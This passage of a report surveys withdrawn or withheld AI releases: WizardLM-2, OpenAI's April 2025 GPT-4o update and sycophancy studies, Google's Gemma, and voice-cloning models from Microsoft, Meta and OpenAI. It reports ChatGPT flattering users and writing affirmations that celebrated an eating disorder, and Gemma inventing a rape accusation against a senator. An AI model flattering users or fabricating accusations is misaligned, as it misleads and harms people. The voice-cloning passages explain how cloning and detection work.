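But this argument relies on results nobody had when the weights were released. Microsoft's team had not run the test, and Vijil ran its own only after the model was out. A developer can run a missed test on a hosted model after release and switch the model off if the results are bad. With open weights, the test is useful only before release, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats every check at that stage as all the more important.

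If the apology is accurate, the check was also weak. Researchers who did not know the current process could put the files on a public website, so the publishing system cannot have required the board's approval. Somebody noticed within hours, which would have been a good response for a hosted product, but these files could already have been downloaded. A simple remedy would be to give control of the company's publishing accounts to people outside the development team, who would upload nothing until the board had approved it.

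Microsoft's later rules do not obviously close this gap. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and leaves other risks to its wider governance programme. That programme would probably cover a fine-tuned copy of somebody else's model, checked mainly for bad language, just as it should have covered WizardLM-2.

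The skipped review is therefore the more serious matter, even though WizardLM-2 turned out to be ordinary. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones in areas where a mistake could kill people. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If a team forgot to run that test before releasing a model, it could not repair the mistake by deleting the files the same afternoon.

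## A ChatGPT update and Google's Gemma, withdrawn from hosted services

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI reversed the update within days and, unlike Microsoft with WizardLM-2, was able to withdraw it completely. Six months later Google removed its model Gemma from one website because a US senator had complained that Gemma invented a criminal accusation against her. Gemma's weights were already public, so most ways of using it remained available.

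### The GPT-4o update, 24 to 29 April 2025

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a language model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate its users too much. ChatGPT's sycophancy that April went well beyond compliments. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI said the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

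OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to notice little and made no announcement. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the harm without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

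OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, said little more than that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

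### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

To make each update, OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software rates them and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts can affect the model's behavior as much as what the signal measures.

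Suppose a user describes a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the rating, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Nobody has asked for flattery, and the main signal still gives the candid answer the higher score, but training now pushes the model the other way. (OpenAI did not publish its real figures.)

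The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the button clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

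OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal, so it is hard to say how much that signal contributed to the problem. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits later findings about people's preferences.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline tests, which used fixed sets of questions and no real users, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it.

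None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff were researching related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on malicious users, while this update was a danger to people who meant no harm.

The A/B test was a particularly poor way to find the fault because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which favoured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, later showed that such approval can mislead. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and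 less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this unease, which nobody could measure, against the update's good scores. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

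The decision to release the update was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI did not say how often that happens. Still, waiting would have had very few drawbacks, since OpenAI had not announced the update and nobody outside the company was expecting it.

OpenAI promised these changes to its release checks:

- Faults of behaviour, including deception, hallucination and personality, can block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
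- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing by staff carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
- Offline and A/B tests improve, as do tests of whether a model follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave. The guide already discouraged sycophancy.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and states their known limitations.

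In its first post, OpenAI had also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities. The most valuable of its promises is to allow a tester's judgement to block a launch, since that could have stopped this update. It is also very hard for outsiders to check, because they seldom hear about updates that a company decides not to ship.

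### Gemma leaves AI Studio

Gemma is a family of fairly small open-weight models that Google makes for developers and researchers. In 2025, people who declared that they were developers could also use it through AI Studio, a Google website for building software with AI.

At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that Gemma had falsely linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to allegations of child abuse. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive with another example. Asked whether anyone had ever accused her of rape, Gemma had made up an accusation by a state trooper during an election campaign in 1987, with links to news articles. Neither the accusation nor the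 trooper existed, her campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She repeated what she had told Erickson, "Shut it down until you can control it," and gave Google a week to explain how this had happened and what it would do.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio and announced the removal on 31 October, the day after the letter. VentureBeat quotes Google as saying that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Google said it had never intended Gemma for consumers or for that use, and was ending access "to prevent this confusion". Developers could still use the model through the API, and Google left the weights available for download.

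Google's explanation has some merit. Small models are poor sources of facts about individuals, and a question that mentions an accusation makes a model likely to continue with one, much as Galactica's citation marker made it likely to produce a reference. But a declaration that anyone can make does little to keep the public out. In that statement, Google also described the problem as a misunderstanding by users and did not promise to reduce the false accusations.

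*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), published by Senator Blackburn's office, quotes at length from her second letter. In it, she reported Google's reply that such hallucinations were unavoidable in all language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy. She objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of other applications and that the removal "does nothing" about those. She was right about this, but the complete shutdown she proposed would not have reached those copies either.

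Her other arguments are weaker. She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault. Gemini's answer does suggest that a better product was possible, but Gemini is a far larger model, and one good answer is little evidence of how often it makes things up. She also accused Google's models of bias against conservatives, but her letters included only two examples and no comparison with what Gemma said about Democrats, which is not enough to show whether the models were biased.

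Gemma was absent from the website only briefly. In April 2026 Google released the next version and, in its announcement *Gemma 4*, invited readers to try the two larger models in AI Studio or download the weights. By then developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times. The announcement's short safety passage covered infrastructure security and did not mention false claims about people.

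### What a hosted withdrawal can reach

OpenAI withdrew its update completely, whereas Google removed only one of many ways to use Gemma. As with the Galactica demo, that may still have protected casual visitors. But the people most at risk from Gemma's mistakes about individuals are those it describes, and the removal does not help them if the same model still answers questions in another company's app.

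Researchers at Stanford University took down the hosted demo of their chatbot, Alpaca, on 21 March 2023, about a week after it opened. Alpaca was a version of Meta's smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. It was prone to hallucination and could write fluent misinformation. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose of publicising the research. The code stayed public, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported, and so did the training data. With these and LLaMA's weights, which had already leaked, anyone could rebuild the model for less than $600.

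### Flattery in other companies' models

Even a complete withdrawal removes only one company's faulty version, and sycophancy is common across the industry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the version of the Stanford study published in *Science*, compared 11 models from seven developers with human advisers. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it near 87%. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers found them at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

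A newer study, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), suggests that the results also depend on whether a person uses the API or the consumer website. Klem and Peters gave posts from the same forum to four companies' models through both. They counted answers that validated a writer who was in the wrong, softened deserved criticism or accepted the writer's slant on events. In a separate test, they described each quarrel to the models from both sides and counted the cases in which a model cleared both people of blame. The table combines all four measures.

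| Model | Sycophantic on the consumer website, % | Sycophantic through the API, % |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4 | 47.1 |

ChatGPT had the highest sycophancy score on the consumer websites, more than a year after OpenAI's promises. This doesn't prove that the promises failed, because nobody ran the same test on the April 2025 update, which might have scored higher, and the measures also count some tact that a friend would show. But the gap between the API and website columns matters to anyone who relies on published tests, because 96% of 113 earlier studies of sycophancy mainly used APIs, whereas most of the public uses the websites. Klem and Peters suspect that the companies' added instructions to be warm and supportive explain part of the gap, though they could not test this. If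 they are right, a company could remove some of the flattery as quickly as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt that Sunday night.

Developers seem to have made progress against the most obvious kind of sycophancy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the leading wording ("Luna is the better choice, right?") than with the neutral wording ("Is Luna the better choice?"). GPT-4o agreed 8 points less often with the leading wording, and the recent GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Newer Claude and Gemini models also resisted the leading wording, but newer DeepSeek models did not.

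But when the user first announced, "I've settled on Luna", and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted questions ending in "right?" as strongly as GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed 48 points more often. A company that checked for sycophancy only with those questions would approve many models that agree more often once a user has announced a choice.

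## Voice cloning research that Microsoft and Meta did not release

Developers withdrew Galactica, WizardLM-2 and the faulty ChatGPT update after the public had started using them. Microsoft and Meta were more cautious with two voice cloning models, which produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. Microsoft described VALL-E in January 2023 and Meta described Voicebox that June, but neither company let the public use its model. Both still published enough detail for other people to build something similar.

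### How VALL-E copies a voice

VALL-E treats speech much as a language model treats text. A language model needs a limited vocabulary, but a digital recording contains 24,000 measurements a second, each with 65,536 possible values. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses EnCodec, an audio compression program that Meta had already made public. EnCodec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. The first code roughly describes the sound, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error. A three-second sample becomes 225 frames, or 1,800 codes.

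To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample, a transcript of it and the new text. VALL-E then works in four steps:

1. It converts the transcript and the new text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.
2. One network takes in the phonemes and the first code of every frame in the sample. It predicts the first code of the next frame, adds it to the sequence and repeats, just as Galactica adds one token after another.
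3. Another network fills in the other seven codes, one layer at a time, for all the new frames at once.
4. EnCodec turns the codes back into sound.

The first network continues a recording in the same voice without being told whose voice to use, because more speech in that voice is the most likely continuation. It also tends to reproduce the room's echo and the speaker's emotion.

VALL-E's two networks learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, at least a hundred times as much speech as earlier systems used. VALL-E still slurred, skipped or repeated some words, and it was worse at accents that are rare in audiobooks.

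### How Voicebox fills in missing speech

*Voicebox*, by Le, Vyas and colleagues, describes a model trained to restore missing stretches of speech. The training software hid part of a recording, and the model filled the gap using the surrounding sound and the full transcript. To clone a voice, a user puts a sample before a blank stretch and supplies the text for both, and Voicebox fills the blank in the same voice. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), a two-second sample is enough. Voicebox can also replace a word in the middle of a recording, whereas VALL-E cannot take account of what comes after a gap because it only works forwards.

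Voicebox represents speech as a spectrogram, in which 80 numbers give the strength of different frequencies in each hundredth of a second. A small network first predicts how long each phoneme will last. The main network then produces the spectrogram by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into realistic data.

During training, the software mixes a real spectrogram with noise in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny constant, the mixture is

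mixture = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × speech

As *t* rises, every number in the spectrogram moves in a straight line from its noise value to its real value. The network learns to predict the direction and speed of that movement from the mixture, the transcript and the surrounding sound. For example, a number that is 2 in the noise and 10 in the real recording is 6 at the halfway point, and the correct speed is 8 throughout.

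When Voicebox generates new speech, it has no real recording to aim for. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict each number's speed, moves all the numbers a short way and repeats. In the example, four equal steps at a speed of 8 would take the number from 2 through 4, 6 and 8 to 10. In practice, the predicted speeds change as the speech takes shape, but fewer than ten steps can give very good results. Finally, a program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

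Meta advertised Voicebox as up to 20 times faster than VALL-E. That figure comes from a setting in which Voicebox ran its main network only twice, taking 0.31 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech. When it ran the network 64 times, it was slightly slower than VALL-E.

### Voicebox against VALL-E

Le and colleagues used the same kind of test as Microsoft. They took four-to-ten-second clips of audiobook readers who were not in the training data. Each model received three seconds of a reader's voice from one clip and had to speak the words of another clip.

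| | Word error rate, % | Similarity to the re-created sample | Similarity to the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 2.2 | not applicable | 0.754 |
| YourTTS | 7.7 | not applicable | 0.337 |
| VALL-E | 5.9 | 0.580 | not reported |
| Voicebox | 1.9 | 0.681 | 0.662 |

The researchers measure the word error rate by transcribing the model's output with speech-recognition software and counting the words that are missing, added or wrong compared with the intended text. The software also makes mistakes when transcribing human speech, so Voicebox's 1.9% does not mean that it speaks more clearly than people do.

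The similarity scores come from a network built to verify speakers' identities. It compares two recordings and gives a score from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more similar voices. Meta's headline scores, 0.681 for Voicebox and 0.580 for VALL-E, compare each model's output with a version of the sample re-created by that model's own audio software. Le and colleagues warn that such scores are not comparable between models with different audio software. They also ran a test in which each model continued a clip from its first three seconds. Compared with the original sound, Voicebox scored 0.593 and VALL-E 0.452, so Voicebox did have an advantage, and it may have been larger than the headline scores suggested.

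YourTTS, an older voice cloning model, was already free to download when Microsoft described VALL-E. In Microsoft's listening test, people rated from 1 to 5 how closely each sample matched the speaker's voice. YourTTS scored 3.45, VALL-E 4.38 and genuine recordings 4.5. Anyone with some technical skill could therefore already make a mediocre copy of a voice, but Microsoft withheld the model that could make a good one.

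### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

In June 2024, *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) announced the first voice-cloning model to reach "human parity", which it defined as speech that did at least as well as genuine recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. The new model chose its audio codes in a way that kept it from getting stuck in a loop, and it could process several frames together to save time.

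Twenty native speakers of American English judged the results for 40 audiobook readers and 60 speakers with a wide range of accents. The table shows their similarity ratings out of 5. They heard two versions of VALL-E 2, and the table includes the better one.

| Test | Genuine recordings | VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook readers | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| Varied accents, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.47 |
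| Varied accents, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.28 |
| Varied accents, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 4.26 |

The listeners compared the naturalness of VALL-E 2's speech with that of genuine recordings on a scale from −3 to 3. The model scored 0.033 for the audiobook readers, practically a tie, and slightly higher for the varied accents.

Listeners rated VALL-E 2's copies as sounding more like the audiobook readers than genuine recordings did. The genuine recordings were other clips by the same readers, and people sound different from one recording to the next. VALL-E 2 copies the tone and room sound of the one sample it receives, which probably explains its higher rating. Speaker-verification software ranked them the other way, with a similarity score of 0.779 for genuine audiobook clips and 0.643 for VALL-E 2.

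The claim therefore holds when people listen to short sentences read aloud and the model has only a brief sample to copy. When the model had longer samples of varied accents, listeners still rated the genuine voice as more similar to the speaker. VALL-E 2 matched the word error rate of the genuine recordings of varied accents only when the researchers generated each sentence five times and kept the best attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests only on these two collections of recordings.

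### What the companies said and what they published

Meta AI said it was not releasing Voicebox's weights or code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published a research paper and audio samples instead.

Microsoft was less explicit. Wang and colleagues warned that people could use VALL-E to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate someone, and said it would be possible to build a detector. Their paper did not say whether Microsoft would release the model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had held it back because of the potential for misuse. Chen and colleagues called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and said Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. They listed the same dangers in the same passage but did not give them as the reason. The statement was still on the model's demonstration page in July 2026. *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft's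 overview of this research, says that any version for real-world use should confirm that speakers have approved the use of their voices and should come with a detector.

Researchers at both companies hoped that the technology could give a voice back to people who had lost theirs through illness or surgery. Withholding the models also prevented this use.

The papers made the models fairly easy to copy. Microsoft had trained VALL-E on public audiobook recordings, with a public compression program and 16 graphics processors, which many universities could match. Chen and colleagues then showed that, on audiobook readers, training with 10,000 hours of speech worked nearly as well as training with 50,000, so anyone copying the method could use a fifth of the data. Both companies kept their weights and code private, but a capable team could recreate them with some months of work.

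### Meta's detector

Meta's researchers also built a program to tell Voicebox's output from genuine speech. They trained it on audiobook recordings and on copies in which Voicebox had replaced 30%, 50% or 90% of the phonemes. It identified every clip correctly, and Meta AI called it "highly effective".

However, Le and colleagues found that such a program could just as easily tell original recordings from the same recordings passed through the vocoder, with none of the words changed, so it was probably recognising traces of the vocoder rather than features of invented speech. They therefore ran a harder test in which the genuine recordings had also been through the vocoder. The last column below is derived from the precision figures they reported.

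| Share of phonemes Voicebox generated | All clips identified correctly, % | Voicebox clips caught, % | Genuine clips wrongly flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7 | 94.2 | 13 |
| 50% | 80.9 | 83.1 | 21 |
| 30% | 70.4 | 68.0 | 27 |

Random guessing would identify half the clips correctly. The detector was weakest when most of the recording was genuine. This is a serious gap because Voicebox is better than earlier models at changing a few words in a real recording. Le and colleagues attribute the weakness to the detector averaging its scores over the whole clip, so that the genuine parts outweigh the false ones. A detector that scored each part separately might do better.

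Le and colleagues did not report testing the detector on speech from other models. A detector that has learned the traces of one vocoder may miss speech from a model that uses a different one. It may also flag a genuine recording cleaned up with similar software. While Meta kept Voicebox private, almost any cloned voice the public heard would come from another model, so the detector would have been most useful if Voicebox had leaked.

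The first version of *Voicebox* (2023) also said Meta planned to investigate artificial fingerprints, which are inaudible marks that a model adds to everything it produces. Looking for these marks is more reliable than looking for accidental traces, but it works only for models whose developers add them.

### Copies and open rivals, 2023 and 2024

Programmers began to copy VALL-E within a week of Microsoft's paper. *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* (2023), dated 11 January, offered code for training such a model but no trained weights. Another programmer wrote code that could train one on a single graphics processor but, like Microsoft, withheld the trained weights to prevent abuse. By the end of August 2023, a team had rebuilt VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version, and posted its weights for anyone to use.

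An unofficial version of Voicebox appeared just as quickly. Its code was last updated on 19 June 2023, three days after Meta's announcement, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Voicebox* page. The whole project takes up 646 kilobytes, far too little to include the weights of a model with 330 million parameters.

Releasing code without weights is only partly equivalent to releasing the model, since users still have to find recordings and train it. Amphion's *VALL-E*, a later rebuild, claims it could match the original "if trained properly". *VALL E Revisited* (2024) adapted the design to smaller speech datasets for researchers with limited resources. Meta's team had also rebuilt VALL-E by June 2023 to compare its speed with Voicebox's.

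For most people, the important date is when they could download a model that already worked. These are some of the main ones:

| Weights available | Model | Developer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | YourTTS | Coqui and academic partners | Older than either withheld model |
| August 2023 | VALL-E X rebuild | Independent programmers | VALL-E's |
| September 2023 | XTTS | Coqui, a start-up | Predicts audio codes, as VALL-E does, but descends from Tortoise, an open model of 2022 |
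| December 2023 | OpenVoice | MyShell, with university researchers | Neither: it produces speech in a stock voice, then changes the voice |
| October 2024 | F5-TTS | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | Voicebox's: fills in missing speech by flow matching |

XTTS and OpenVoice were popular and easy to use, but neither has scores on the audiobook test that Microsoft and Meta used, so it is hard to say how close they came to those companies' models. F5-TTS can be roughly compared with Voicebox. Its reported word error rate was about 2.4% and its similarity score was 0.66 on a slightly different selection of audiobook clips, compared with Voicebox's 1.9% and 0.662. F5-TTS was also simpler to train because it did not use a separate network for the length of each phoneme, as Voicebox did.

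If an equivalent has to match Voicebox's quality, the lag was therefore about 16 months, from June 2023 to October 2024. If any usable download counts, the lag was about two months for Voicebox and about seven for VALL-E, because the VALL-E X rebuild was out by the end of August 2023. The shorter lags are probably the better guide to the risk of phone fraud, since a fraudster calling over a poor line may not need Voicebox's quality. Commercial services were also selling voice cloning in 2023, though they could cut off abusers.

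The two methods also influenced later models differently. XTTS and OpenVoice would probably have appeared at about the same time if Microsoft and Meta had published nothing, because they grew out of other work. F5-TTS draws far more on Voicebox, so by publishing the method, Meta helped end the advantage it had kept by withholding the weights.

### VibeVoice, released and partly withdrawn

Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 private but openly released another speech model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025, as a tool for producing long conversations such as podcasts. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), it could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. It could also clone voices, using a sample that the user supplied for each speaker.

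VibeVoice combines ideas from both earlier approaches. Like VALL-E, it uses a language model to generate speech one step at a time. At each step, a small additional network refines noise into continuous numbers that describe the next piece of sound, rather than choosing from a fixed list of codes. This refinement is closely related to flow matching.

Microsoft took the project down within about ten days. In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was fraud, sexual material, impersonation of public figures or something milder. In an early version of the notice, which survives in a copy of the project, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer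 could meet that standard with open weights. Microsoft later dropped the condition and said only that it had removed the code.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. A copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the weights of the larger version as "Disabled" but still links to those of the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller version can produce the full 90 minutes of speech, compared with about 45 for the larger. Microsoft did not explain why it treated the two versions differently, but it may have judged the larger one more dangerous because it sounded better.

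In December 2025 Microsoft released an even smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, which begins speaking while text is still arriving. This time the company supplied ready-made voices and left out the component that would let users load a recording of someone else. This is a more promising precaution than a notice about intended use, because an impersonator would have to rebuild the missing component before cloning anyone's voice. Ordinary users, who may only want a pleasant voice for an app, still get most of what they need.

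None of this affected the copies of the larger VibeVoice model. Users had set up a backup of the code by 4 September 2025, the day before Microsoft's notice, and soon promised software for fine-tuning the model. Unlike the WizardLM team, Microsoft was now responding to misuse it had seen, but it had no better way of recalling the weights.

The copies have since become easier to use. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts the larger model to a standard software library, so a programmer can load it with a few lines of code. It was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. *VibeVoice CoreAI* compresses the same model to run on a powerful enough Mac, so a user can clone a voice without sending the recording to any company.

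## OpenAI's Voice Engine and the spread of voice cloning

Microsoft and Meta never let the public use VALL-E or Voicebox. OpenAI added its voice cloning model, Voice Engine, to ChatGPT in September 2023 and withheld only the ability to clone a voice of the user's choice. It announced that feature on 29 March 2024 but gave only about ten developers access. By then, other companies had been selling voice cloning to the public for more than a year.

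### One model, two uses

Voice Engine generates speech from a text and a 15-second voice sample, in much the same way as Voicebox. It needs no training for a new speaker, so the same model can imitate a hired actor or somebody's neighbour, depending only on the sample. OpenAI could therefore put the model into its products and supply all the samples itself to prevent users from cloning voices.

OpenAI started choosing professional actors for ChatGPT's voices in May 2023, with the help of talent agencies and casting directors. Actors also recorded a 15-second sample for each of the six preset voices it sold through its API. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company limited the ChatGPT launch to actors' voices because the technology brought new risks. OpenAI had therefore decided by September 2023 to hold cloning back, six months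 before it told the public about the option.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who outside OpenAI could clone a chosen voice |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Built Voice Engine | Nobody |
| September 2023 | Used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies | Nobody |
| November 2023 | Sold six preset voices through the API | Nobody among ordinary customers |
| Late 2023 | Began private tests of custom voices | A small group of partners |
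| 29 March 2024 | Announced custom voices | About 10 developers |
| December 2025 | Announced broader access | Business customers it approved |

OpenAI had planned a larger trial, telling reporters earlier in March 2024 that up to 100 developers would be able to apply. A spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024) that the company dropped the plan after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists. The cancelled trial mattered less than OpenAI's refusal to set a date for a general release, because 100 developers would have been very few compared with ChatGPT's audience.

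This caution also required OpenAI to give up fairly little business. Fortune (2024) noted a trademark application of 19 March that suggested the company wanted to sell speech recognition and voice assistants, and an assistant works well with a preset voice.

### Rules for partners and advice to everyone else

OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine for several projects while it was unavailable to the public. Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs for children, and HeyGen translated videos into other languages in the original speaker's voice. Spotify did the same with podcasts, according to NDTV. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using only the audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

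OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) lists what partners had to accept:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
- They could not let individual users create voices of their own.
- They had to tell listeners that AI had generated the voice.

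OpenAI monitored how partners used the model and added an inaudible watermark to its output so that the company could identify clips made with it. The ban on letting users create voices probably did the most to prevent abuse, because it left the choice of voices to a few companies that could lose their access. The watermark protected the public less because, like the fingerprints Meta had considered for Voicebox, it could not be used to detect clones made with other models.

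OpenAI said that any wide release of voice-cloning technology, by any company, should have two further safeguards. The first was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and the second was a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list might stop someone from impersonating a president, but it would not protect private people, such as a grandmother whose caller sounds like her grandson, so they depend on the consent check.

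OpenAI also proposed that banks stop using voices to identify customers, since a good enough clone might pass the check. It called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster work on ways to trace where a recording came from. The advice to banks was the most practical, because a bank can follow it alone and it works against clones from any source.

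### Custom voices for approved customers

OpenAI now sells voice cloning, but only to customers it approves. In March 2025 OpenAI was still "exploring ways" to let developers bring their own voices, and BGR found Voice Engine limited to a short list of partners more than a year after its announcement. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for companies that wanted a distinctive voice for their brand or customer support. These companies had to apply through OpenAI's sales staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced that the company had added custom voices to its newest speech model for developers.

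To clone a voice, an approved customer must upload two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent", and the upload fails if they depart from the script. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate, and the system rejects it if the speaker does not match the first recording. OpenAI allows each organisation at most 20 cloned voices, too few for a customer to run a cloning app for the public.

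This is close to the consent check that OpenAI called for in 2024. Its instructions to developers do not mention a no-go list, though the company may use one without publicizing it.

Any API customer can also create a voice without a recording or consent by writing a description, such as "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch". OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person, and a description is a poor way to copy a private individual whose voice was not in the model's training data.

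### Cloning services already on sale

ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users had used it to fake recordings of celebrities reading out racist abuse, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. The service came out about 14 months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and eight months before OpenAI put the model into ChatGPT without cloning. ElevenLabs' copies were good enough to cause the same concern as Voice Engine's, but it is hard to say which were better in 2024 because OpenAI published samples of Voice Engine's speech without test scores.

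Two years later, most sellers still made little effort to check consent. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked them only to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that these four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent.

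Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports thought users could easily get around it. A user could, for example, clone the voice on a service with weaker checks and generate the statement there. OpenAI's consent sentence may have the same weakness, so OpenAI has good reason to vet its customers too.

The test was small and covered only what happens before a service creates a voice. A company that asks users to tick a box may still watch for abuse afterwards and close accounts. But a fraudster may already have used the recording by then, and one convincing phone call can be enough to defraud someone.

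### Can listeners tell a clone from the real voice?

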